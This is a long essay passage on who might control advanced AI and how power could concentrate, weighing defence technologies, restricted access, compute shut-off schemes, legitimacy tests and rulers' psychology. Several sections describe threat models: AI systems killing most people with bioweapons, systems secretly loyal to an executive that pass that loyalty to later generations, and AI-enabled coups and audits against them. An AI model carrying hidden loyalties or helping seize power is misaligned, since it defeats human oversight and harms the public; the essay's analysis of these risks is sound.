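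Bostrom had already recommended developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, but he doubts that this is enough where attack keeps the advantage even after both have matured. Buterin's objection to the High-tech Panopticon is that the danger often comes from the centre. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. His general point is that a central authority can make mistakes that affect everyone and may also suppress the evidence. This doesn't depend on the origin of Covid, which remains disputed.

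### Estimates for disease and computer security

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, roughly estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles.

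The claim about measles holds only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, and a disease dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring the number of new cases down to between 0.7 and 1, which is just about enough, but a factor of 10 would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures. If half of all infections happened in places without improved air, that measure would cut transmission by a factor of only 1.6, and the three together by about 7. That would still stop a disease in which each case infects three others, but not measles or an engineered virus that spreads as easily.

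These figures are guesses about technologies that mostly aren't in wide use yet. They also concern natural diseases, whereas somebody designing a weapon could look for ways around the defences. Buterin accepts that a biological war would remain extremely dangerous, but he argues that even a good chance of partial failure might deter a powerful AI system from attacking. That risk might also deter a government, which has a lot to lose too, but it wouldn't deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

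In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually. He cites a fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code written with the best security techniques. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile, and he admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. His stronger argument is that an attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding bugs will find plenty of them, but if everyone has the tool, developers can use it to find and fix bugs before they release their software.

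A simple model shows why better tools might help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The developer and an attacker each search for them with a tool, and both tools have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Before release, the developer fixes every flaw it finds.

| Chance that a tool finds a given flaw | Flaws left after the developer's check | Flaws the attacker then finds, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
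|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

Improving the tools from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50% nearly triples the number of flaws the attacker finds, even though the developer has the same tools. Further improvement helps the developer, but an attacker who needs only one way in remains likely to succeed until the tools are almost perfect. The model also assumes the developer can repair everything in time. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody updates, so better tools help only the attacker there.

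So the important questions are how good defensive tools can get and how quickly people will install them. In a forum discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences before they need them. He pointed out that even Covid didn't lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. To encourage earlier action, Buterin has suggested making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system hijacks it and causes catastrophic harm, which would give them a financial reason to secure it. That might work for companies, but Buterin expects military projects to be the main source of danger, and governments usually exempt their armed forces from such rules.

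Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting possible victims is better than hunting down attackers, but he doesn't think it is always possible. Societies catch murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. He also thinks that if AI is improving very fast, defenders whose systems are six months behind the attacker's would probably lose. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in the same discussion that six months is short compared with the years it takes to build physical weapons and infrastructure. He took this as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

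Buterin similarly argues that defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. If he is right, concentrating control would help create the vulnerability that its supporters want it to solve. This is a good reply to anyone who fears a rogue AI system or a hostile government. It is less convincing about a small group with a cheap weapon, because such a group could do enormous damage without being ahead of anybody.

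### Restricted versions for most people

Societies can also give most people a restricted version of a powerful AI system and reserve the most dangerous functions for a few. OpenAI's 2026 limits on the cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model are an example. Bostrom proposed something similar for biology, where governments could require customers to order DNA from a small number of closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

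Rough arithmetic suggests that arrangements of this kind could provide most of the safety that people hope to get from a sole ruler. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If only 10,000 people had access to the dangerous functions, and they were no worse than average, the expected number of would-be destroyers among them would be 0.01 at that rate. Restricting access to one person would reduce that number to 0.000001, a further drop of less than 0.01. Nearly all the gain comes from going from billions of users to thousands, and those thousands could work for different governments, companies and universities.

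The people who get access might be safer than average because of screening, or more dangerous because such power attracted them. A thief might also copy the system, and would have more opportunities to do so with ten thousand users than with one. Far more than one person in a million might use dangerous AI to seize power, even with no wish to destroy civilisation. If one user in a hundred would do that, 10,000 users would include about 100 such people. The system would therefore have to require several people's approval before anybody could use its most dangerous functions.

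Restricting access also gives power to whoever sets the restrictions. If a company alone decides who gets the full system, most people have capable AI, but the company still controls the most important capabilities. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted actors, such as Congress and auditors, so that nobody has much more powerful AI than everyone else. For example, if an AI company used its best system to influence a vote, legislators would need a similarly capable system to notice. The public could also set the restrictions through a legislature. Anyone could then use the same system, and it would refuse to help with weapons because voters or their representatives had decided that it should refuse.

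Some controls let people stop AI without giving them the power to direct it. Buterin suggests building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, all sign an approval each week. The approvals would cover every device or none, so nobody could use the scheme to shut down a rival while keeping their own systems running. Any one body could still cause enormous disruption by refusing to sign, and might use that power to extract concessions. But it would have far less power than a sole ruler, because it could not make the systems do anything.

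It might be possible to limit surveillance in a similar way. Several institutions could jointly operate AI monitors that report only whether a laboratory is making a dangerous pathogen, and outside experts could check the software. Encryption could prevent any one institution from reading the underlying data. Somebody would still have to decide what the monitors look for, and a government could misuse them to detect political dissent. If a plan like this worked, though, it would help prevent mass destruction without letting anyone watch everybody.

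### What this means for collective control

The case against dispersal hardly applies to collective control, because a voter can't order a biological weapon on his own. Bostrom's democratic world republic could ban dangerous research, inspect laboratories and prevent wars, just as a world dictatorship could. If a technology made strong prevention necessary, people would still have to decide whether those who carried it out should answer to the public.

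One weakness of collective control is that it is hard to combine with secrecy. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, as in the earlier example, a government that publicly explained its ban on nuclear physics would be telling everyone how to build a bomb. Voters can't judge a policy if they aren't allowed to know the reason for it. They could elect representatives with access to the secrets, as some parliaments do to oversee intelligence agencies, but those representatives would then be a small group whose decisions outsiders couldn't fully check. This is a reason to keep some technical details from the public, but not to let the people who know them control everything else that AI does.

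The slowness of international agreement may be a bigger problem. Bostrom observes that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the danger of war between the United States and the Soviet Union and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort led only to what he considers limited disarmament. The United States and Russia have scrapped most of their Cold War warheads, but they still have thousands. A new weapon might leave much less time for an agreement. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said he wanted international control of advanced AI by something no more dangerous than the UN Security Council, and thought this could work even if attack generally beats defence. A reader, Noah Weinberger, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a treaty with real force is unlikely without major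 reform.

If no joint authority could act in time, a single dominant government might be the only one able to prevent a catastrophe. That would justify giving it emergency powers over the dangerous technology, but it could still be a democracy with courts and elections. Supporters of single-ruler control would have to show that even such a government would be too slow or too divided to respond. Bostrom instead concludes that, because agreements take so long, waiting for a dangerous technology to appear before building the institutions to control it may leave too little time.

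## The view that who rules, and how they came to rule, matters more than how many

On one view, who controls advanced AI and how they came to power matter more than whether they are one person or nine. A president who refuses to leave when her term ends and a general who takes the capital with drones would both be sole rulers, but they would have come to power differently and might use it differently. Even if some concentration of control over AI proved unavoidable, people would still have to choose between kinds of it.

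A good argument for this view is that adding rulers makes people safer mainly when the rulers are independent and can stop one another, as in the earlier model of rulers with vetoes. A president who still needs judges and generals to cooperate may therefore face more resistance than a council of like-minded friends. The number of rulers only roughly indicates how much independent opposition a ruler faces.

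### Five possible holders

The table compares five possible holders of control that nobody outside could overrule. The aims listed are guesses based on what each holder would have to do to gain and keep power.

| Holder | How the holder gets the position | Who can restrain the holder today | Likely aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected head of state who escapes constitutional limits | Wins an election, then removes or ignores the limits | Courts, legislators, voters, officials and soldiers | Staying in office, avoiding prosecution, a political programme |
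| Authoritarian party-state | Leaders rise through the party | Rivals inside the party | The party's survival, order at home, national power |
| Company's chief executive | Founds the company or wins over its board | Directors, investors, staff, competitors and the state | Profit, technical ambition, personal ideals |
| Joint company-government council | Governments and companies appoint members | Each side, if it has a veto, and legislators, if they can see what happens | Security and profit |
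| Coalition of states | Each member state chooses its own government | Voters in each state, and members that threaten to leave | Defence, prosperity, staying ahead of outsiders |

Elected heads of state start out more accountable than any other single person in the table, but AI could help them escape that accountability from within the system. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent investigated for every minor offence and leave her supporters alone. She could also put loyal AI systems into bodies that exist to check her, such as electoral commissions. All this might require little change to the written constitution.

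A party-state already faces few outside checks, but it still depends on people to watch and punish other people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could remove that limit. He thinks a powerful enough system could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so openly.

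Chief executives have no army, no police and no right to make laws. Amodei considers these state powers the main thing AI companies lack, because many of the steps towards an AI autocracy would be illegal for a company or at least look very suspicious. But the companies run large data centres and know best how to use the models. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whose opinions they could shape. Inside the company, an executive may face little resistance. Forethought worries that executives could demand unmonitored access to the most capable systems, arguing that it makes them more productive, and then give those systems work that employees would have questioned.

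On a joint council, the company and the government could veto each other, but the arrangement may also remove two outside checks, because each is one of the few bodies strong enough to restrain the other. The number of seats wouldn't show who was in charge either. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the company that steered the council held only three of its nine seats.

In an essay from June 2026, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and defend one another, while denying chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Voters in every member state could still remove their own government. People outside the coalition would have no vote on what it did to them, though Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. One member could also end up in control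 of the coalition if it made most of the AI.

How long these differences last depends on succession. If control of AI passed from one ruler to another for centuries, the first ruler's character would matter less than the way each ruler picked the next. A party has a procedure for replacing its leaders, but a president who has abolished elections may not. The first ruler's character would matter much longer if that person could permanently set the AI systems' aims.

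### Amodei's order, and what it measures

Amodei lists four kinds of actor who might use AI to seize power, starting with the one that worries him most: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He considers how much access each has to AI, how much political power it already has, and whether it has a history of repression. China scores high on all three. It is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs.

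Democracies come second among Amodei's worries. AI tools need so few people to operate them that the safeguards against an army or an intelligence service turning on its own population could fail, and he thinks some are already eroding. He still wants to arm democracies with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. Undemocratic countries where foreign companies build data centres worry him less than China does. Their governments could seize the machines and run advanced AI on them, but that wouldn't enable them to develop better AI.

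This list ranks threats rather than outcomes, so an actor can come low on it because it is unlikely to succeed, even if its success would be terrible. Amodei puts companies last largely because they lack the powers of a state, but that is weak evidence of how a chief executive would treat people after acquiring those powers. Much of what an executive would have to do to acquire them would be illegal, so one who succeeded might be worse than the average executive.

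Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "curious" that Amodei ranks them only fourth among the likely culprits. If controlling AI gives people power over everyone else, the organisations that build and run it seem to have an advantage. Forethought doesn't rank the likely culprits, but it considers the leaders of AI projects best placed to give AI systems secret loyalties.

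China's place at the top is also disputed. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a country's authoritarianism is internal and doesn't make the country a threat to others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the party's repression. Zvi adds that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on other nations.

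This objection is stronger against a claim about who will try to dominate the world than against a claim about what would happen after someone succeeded. How a government treats people who can't remove it is some evidence of how it would treat foreigners who couldn't remove it either. But a democracy's record at home is weaker evidence, because its citizens can vote their government out.

### Would a democracy's lead stay democratic?

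*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American lead in AI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and he fears that a dictator who had it could make rebellion impossible. He also thinks a comfortable lead would give democracies time to make their systems safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would force them to rush. He expects the US government to take charge of the work and prefers that to leaving superintelligence with a company's chief executive, because the government has a chain of command and old institutions that limit it.

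Amodei makes a similar case in his June essay. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that nobody has shown how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, since factories, energy, allies and logistics also matter. He asks how China would react if the United States were about to get an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why anybody should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

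His last question raises a more general objection, that even a democracy's lead may end in one person's rule. Suppose an American defence agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. Congress could order the agency to hand over control, but the head could refuse, and if the president sent the army to the agency's data centres, the AI could defeat it. If this is right, democracy would continue only as long as whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

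The objection assumes that one person would gain uncontested control before anyone could respond. That is less likely if progress is gradual, if several organisations have similar systems, or if the armed forces don't yet depend on AI. Developers could also train systems to refuse to help overthrow the constitution. Someone would have to ensure that they did so while courts and legislators could still inspect the training, because afterwards it might be too late to compel them. Nobody yet knows how to write or enforce a law requiring this, so the objection remains serious even if it overstates how likely dictatorship is.

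A rough calculation shows how much the objection matters. On the scale where extinction is worth 0 and a great future 100, suppose that continued democracy is worth 60 and rule by either a party-state or an American dictator is worth 20. Suppose also that the party-state will lead unless the United States races ahead. If a US lead has a 50% chance of ending in dictatorship, its expected value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. Racing would then be worthwhile even if it added almost a 50% chance of extinction. If the chance of dictatorship is 90%, a US lead is worth only 24, and racing is a mistake if it adds more than about a 17% chance of extinction.

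All these figures are invented, and they leave out the option of slowing down together. If a joint slowdown were available and worth 50, racing would be worse whenever a US lead had more than a 25% chance of ending in dictatorship, even if the race itself were perfectly safe. The case for a democratic lead therefore depends heavily on what the democracy does to protect itself from its own leaders.

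Amodei tries to meet this difficulty by arguing that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as clearly illegitimate. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because a democracy may need them to defend itself but a leader could turn them against the public.

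### Process, accountability and transparency

People who think it matters how rulers come to power need a way to tell good routes from bad ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its models to have, offers three tests of whether power is legitimate. Anthropic wants its models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, much as soldiers can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

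The test of process is whether people gain or use power by methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning elections or making better products. Fraud, coercion and getting round constitutional limits all fail. The test of accountability is whether courts, elections, a free press or other institutions can check that power, and the test of transparency is whether people act openly or depend on concealment.

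An elected president comes to power by a legitimate process, but she fails the test of process once she bypasses the constitution. From then on she is also unaccountable, even if she acts openly. The leaders of a party-state are not accountable to anyone outside the party, and they also fail on process if only genuine elections can confer the right to govern. A chief executive might do better than either on process, because a company can become dominant just by selling the best AI. But the executive is no longer accountable once the company is too powerful for courts and regulators to control.

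A joint council could meet the standard for process if a legislature created it by law, but its members would probably have military and commercial secrets, so it might do badly on transparency. A coalition of democracies does best overall. It could act by treaty, publish its rules and answer to voters in each member state. It would still not be accountable to people in other countries, and if one member secretly gained control of the coalition's AI, the treaty would no longer describe who held power.

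Although none of the tests is about the number of rulers, a single ruler and a small group both fail on accountability by definition, because nobody can effectively overrule the single ruler and the small group answers to nobody outside it. The tests can help people judge incomplete concentrations of power, or compare two rulers who both fail. They don't support the idea that control by one person would be legitimate if the right person gained it fairly. This agrees with the philosophical view that the public must be able to withdraw its authorisation.

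Anthropic also wrote these tests, and it has a stake in how people apply them. A critique in Lawfare argues that the company overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down where power over the AI's behaviour lies. Publishing the document makes the company more transparent, but the public didn't authorise it and can't amend it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* adds that the constitution doesn't govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. If so, the rules that compare Claude to a conscientious soldier don't apply to the models most directly connected to military force.

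### What the route says about the ruler

In a real emergency, a legislature can openly hand power to someone who may never have wanted it, and can set a date on which that power expires. When the date comes, everyone can see whether the ruler gives it up, and courts and parties that could resume normal government still exist. A ruler can also fake an emergency, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, where a head of state carries out a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and then invokes emergency powers.

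Gradual economic dominance leaves no such moment. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described how it might happen in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue, but the parties use AI systems from big technology companies to choose their candidates, and the systems favour people who support the companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. People are getting richer and go along with it. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

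People who come to power this way may be no crueller than other successful executives, since the route mainly rewards commercial skill and political connections. They might not think of themselves as rulers. Nobody has broken the constitution, so voters could in principle take control back at any election, but they may find it hard to organise against a loss of power that they can't date or blame on anyone, especially if the oligarchs' own systems provide most people's information.

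A secret or violent seizure gives the clearest evidence about character, because the person has deceived colleagues, attacked the government or both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the people who could take control are ruthless, and that they are 20 times as likely as the others to try a violent seizure. About 69% of the people who try would then be ruthless, since 0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) = 0.69. If ruthless people were only twice as likely as others to take emergency powers, 18% of the people who took them would be ruthless. If ruthlessness made no difference to who came to dominate the economy, 10% of the people who did so would be ruthless. This calculation leaves out any effect that power has on people afterwards.

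AI could weaken this evidence by making a seizure easier. Forethought suspects that many people would try to seize power only if they had an obvious opportunity. If AI let such people take over without recruiting any soldiers, ruthless people might be only three times as likely as others to try, and their share of those who tried would fall to 25%. That wouldn't be much comfort, because there would probably be more attempts. Forethought's view does suggest that removing easy opportunities could prevent many seizures, even if a determined plotter could still get round the safeguards.

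Returning to shared rule would be hardest after a secret or violent seizure of power, because anyone who took power illegally would have good reason to fear prison after giving it up. AI systems secretly loyal to an executive would add to the difficulty. If the executive had ordered one generation of systems to build the same loyalty into the next, and those systems had spread through the army and civil service, people would have to replace the executive and also find every compromised system, perhaps with the help of AI that was itself compromised.

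A person can also gain power by more than one route. Forethought describes a fictional government project whose director has broad legal authority to build superintelligence for national security. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he secretly has all later systems made loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director's robots surround the White House. The director was openly appointed, and he may have believed throughout that he was preventing something worse. An open appointment is therefore reassuring only if other people can still check what happens later.

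### One national project, several companies or a shared body

Who ends up with power will depend partly on who builds the AI. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. It also thinks the first project to automate its own research could leave competitors far behind. Governments might also merge projects to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

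A single national project would end the race between that country's companies, and it might be easier to guard than several. An elected government would be in charge, which is why Aschenbrenner prefers it to private control. But Forethought thinks a sole leading project would significantly raise the risk of a coup. The army would probably use the project's AI systems, and nobody outside would have AI good enough to check those systems for hidden loyalties. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that nobody can use it to stage a coup.

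Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the question in more detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means AI about as capable as people in all areas. They found it unclear whether merging the Western projects would reduce racing overall, because it might intensify the race with China. The effect on security was also unclear, since one big project would be better defended but would attract more spying. They were more confident that merging would concentrate power, so they opposed it.

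When several companies build advanced AI, each has people and systems that can audit the others' work, and an army can buy from more than one of them. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of a country's military AI, and one has secretly made its systems loyal to its head, who would then control a quarter of the forces. That might still be enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, so the other three suppliers' systems would have to be able to respond quickly. Having several companies also doesn't reduce the concentration of power within each one, and they would still have a commercial reason to rush.

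A multinational body would spread control across governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought researchers, looks at Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under American leadership. Member countries shared the costs and had votes in proportion to their investment. The United States began with a majority of the votes because it had most of the technology and put in most of the money. This precedent is encouraging because the leading country agreed to share control while it was still far ahead. But no member could have used the satellites to conquer the others. If an AI project's data centres were all in the United States, an American president could seize them regardless of the voting rules.

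Bostrom proposes a model closer to present arrangements in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI within rules set by a government, and people and governments around the world would be encouraged to buy shares in them. The plan also includes better corporate governance and protection against a government confiscating the companies. He considers it very imperfect but argues that it would include more of the world than a national project would and be quicker to set up than a new international organisation, which matters if advanced AI is only a few years away.

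Wealthier people would own more shares, which weakens the plan as a way to share power. A person with no savings would own nothing, and a small shareholder would get dividends without much influence over what the AI did. Wide ownership could give more people a reason to resist confiscation, and a large foreign stake might make the host government's rivals less desperate to catch up. But wide ownership would share income more reliably than control. It would also leave the company's executives and the host government as the two most powerful parties, so much would depend on how well they could restrain each other.

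### Checks that strengthen someone else

Protecting people from one powerful group often means giving another group more power, as 80,000 Hours warns about government oversight of AI companies. Hadshar gave Qureshi the less obvious example of audits for secret loyalties. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its systems if the government used them to seize power. Audits that protected the public from companies would also find and remove that safeguard.

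This problem arose in practice in February 2026, when the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company already had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

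The government could argue that elected officials and the courts, not a private company, should decide how the army uses lawful technology. If every supplier could impose its own conditions, unelected executives would have a veto over national defence. Anthropic argues that existing law may permit too much. Amodei points out that the US government can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and that AI makes this far more revealing than it was when the law was made. A demand for all lawful uses therefore includes uses that legislators never considered.

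There is a danger whether the company or the government wins. If the company wins, it keeps a check on a president who might turn AI against the public, but it also establishes that a company can decide what the army may do. If the government wins, it ends one form of company power but gains tools that could help a president evade constitutional limits. If one company refuses a president's request, the president may also be able to buy from another. Having several companies therefore limits the power of each executive, including the power to check the state.

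In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that deals mainly with how the companies police themselves. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

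Internal controls and outside auditors could make it harder for a chief executive to misuse a company's AI in secret, provided the auditors had enough access and the executive couldn't dismiss them. But an overseer chosen by the president would answer to the president, so any real influence the overseer had over the companies would also give the White House power over them. An overseer without influence would leave the companies mostly supervising themselves.

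Amodei's June essay includes several proposals that would let other people and institutions check those who control AI. A court or a legal review panel could have an off switch for autonomous weapons. Congress could ban the use of such weapons inside the country and stop the government from using purchases to get around privacy protections. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action could have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used against them. Amodei also wants AI companies to accept more separation of powers than is normal in business, and cites as an example the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

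These measures would still need someone to enforce them, and a president who already controlled an automated army could ignore a judge. But they can restrain a president or an executive without giving the other command of the AI. A judge with an off switch could stop an illegal order but couldn't order an attack, and a citizen with good AI advice could challenge the state without being able to govern it.

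## Who would gain absolute power, and what it would do to them

Whether a sole ruler would use advanced AI cruelly depends on who gets the position (selection) and on what holding it does to them (change). Evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about the other. For example, a corrupt official may have become corrupt in office or sought the office for the bribes, and their record looks much the same either way.

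### Malevolent people and the pursuit of power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that some of the worst people are unusually likely to end up in charge. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad". Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and need admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. These traits tend to go together and stay fairly stable over a lifetime. People have them to different degrees. Sadism, for example, ranges from enjoying a political opponent's mishap, which is common, to enjoying the sight of torture, which is rare.

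Malevolent people often want power more than others do, and the same traits may help them get it. Where the rule of law has broken down, anyone reluctant to betray or kill is at a disadvantage. Malevolent people can also be hard to recognise. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill as saying that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, so they may know least about those with enough self-control to stay out of it. Because clever people can lie on questionnaires, Althaus and Baumann want candidates for posts such as head of government or chief executive to take tests that are hard to cheat.

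They acknowledge that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who caused disasters, and that extremist ideologies have probably done more harm than individual personalities. They reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm. They still say the evidence that malevolent leaders raise long-term risks is fairly weak.

### How common are dark traits among leaders?

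Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, assessed 203 managers and executives whose companies had picked them for development programmes. About 4% reached the threshold researchers commonly use for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1% of the general population. But that was only eight people, so the true rate among such managers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

Reviews that combine many studies find only weak links between psychopathic or narcissistic traits and becoming a leader. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found a correlation of about 0.07 for psychopathic traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 for narcissism.

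Those numbers are small, but becoming the sole ruler of the world would involve extreme selection, which can magnify the effect of a weak relationship. Suppose a dark trait and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve, and rulers come from the most successful one in a million people. The table shows how many of those rulers would be in the top 2.3% of the population for the trait.

| Correlation between the trait and success in gaining power | Share of rulers in the top 2.3% for the trait |
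|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.07 | 5% |
| 0.16 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 49% |

If the correlations from ordinary workplaces also held for rulers, people with extreme traits would be two to five times as common among rulers as in the population, but most rulers wouldn't be extreme. The figure of 0.4 is invented, because nobody has measured the correlation for people who seize a government. It is probably higher than for people who become supervisors, because seizing a government usually involves treason.

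Some dark traits may even make a leader more effective. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) analysed 121 experts' ratings of 42 presidents. Boldness, one component of psychopathy, was associated with better ratings for leadership and handling crises. Impulsive antisocial traits were associated with impeachment resolutions and tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates. All these presidents had to deal with Congress and the courts, so the study can't show what a bold president would do without them.

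### Might AI select for foresight instead?

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who rose by impressing, outmanoeuvring or frightening others. A reply to MacAskill's *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests that taking over with AI might require less political manoeuvring and will to dominate, and more technical foresight and understanding of what is at stake. The reply is evidently by the computer scientist Wei Dai, since it cites his essay *Morality is Scary* to explain its author's low opinion of the average person's values. Dai agrees with MacAskill that a global dictator would probably have worse values than is ideal. But he thinks the better comparison is with the average person, and he isn't sure the dictator's values would be worse than that person's.

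This is plausible for the head of an AI project, who could take over without any general's loyalty. But foresight only shows people that they could seize control, and they still have to want to. Davidson points out that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and less on their long-term goals. A plotter who gives AI systems secret loyalties also has to deceive colleagues, perhaps for years. AI may therefore weaken the selection for charm and intimidation but not for dishonesty.

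Some people might seize power reluctantly. 80,000 Hours says someone might take control because others are racing to build unsafe AI and concentrated power seems the lesser evil. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd thinks scrupulous people would overcome their reluctance if an AI system they trusted told them that everyone might die otherwise. Some decent people would then be among those seeking power. But a ruthless person could cite the same advice, and outsiders wouldn't know whether the system had given it unprompted.

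### Does secure power improve people?

Herd also thinks that what happens to rulers after they take over matters more than what they are like at the start. He debated this with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*. The two exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising his statement to answer the other's. Herd accepts that powerful people are somewhat worse than average. But he disputes the saying that power corrupts, because he thinks the competition for power, rather than power itself, has corrupted rulers so far.

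Herd starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than ill and behave better when they feel safe. No ruler in history has been safe, because losing power could mean death or torture for them and their family. A sole ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no shortages, and truthful advice on request. Herd expects an ordinary person in that position to behave better and, over a long enough time, to become a better person. He puts the chance of a truly horrible result at 1–10% if one of the people most likely to gain control does so, but stresses that he is very unsure.

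80,000 Hours also assumes that rulers' power would be secure, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its profile argues that even well-meaning rulers would then have no incentive to keep serving other people. They would be tempted to ignore other people's interests whenever those became inconvenient, and would suffer no consequences for it. The profile accepts part of Herd's case, agreeing that a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational motive to censor or torture dissidents, though spite or fanaticism might still lead one to do so.

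Both claims about incentives seem right. A ruler whom nobody can threaten has no practical reason either to imprison dissidents or to feed them, so what happens to everyone else depends on what the ruler wants.

Herd also has a more modest argument that doesn't require the ruler to improve. In reply to a critic, he wrote that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that slightly preferring people's wellbeing to their suffering would probably be enough, because the ruler could tell the AI to make people's lives better. The ruler would have to give up very little. If AI multiplied world output a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times what the world produces now.

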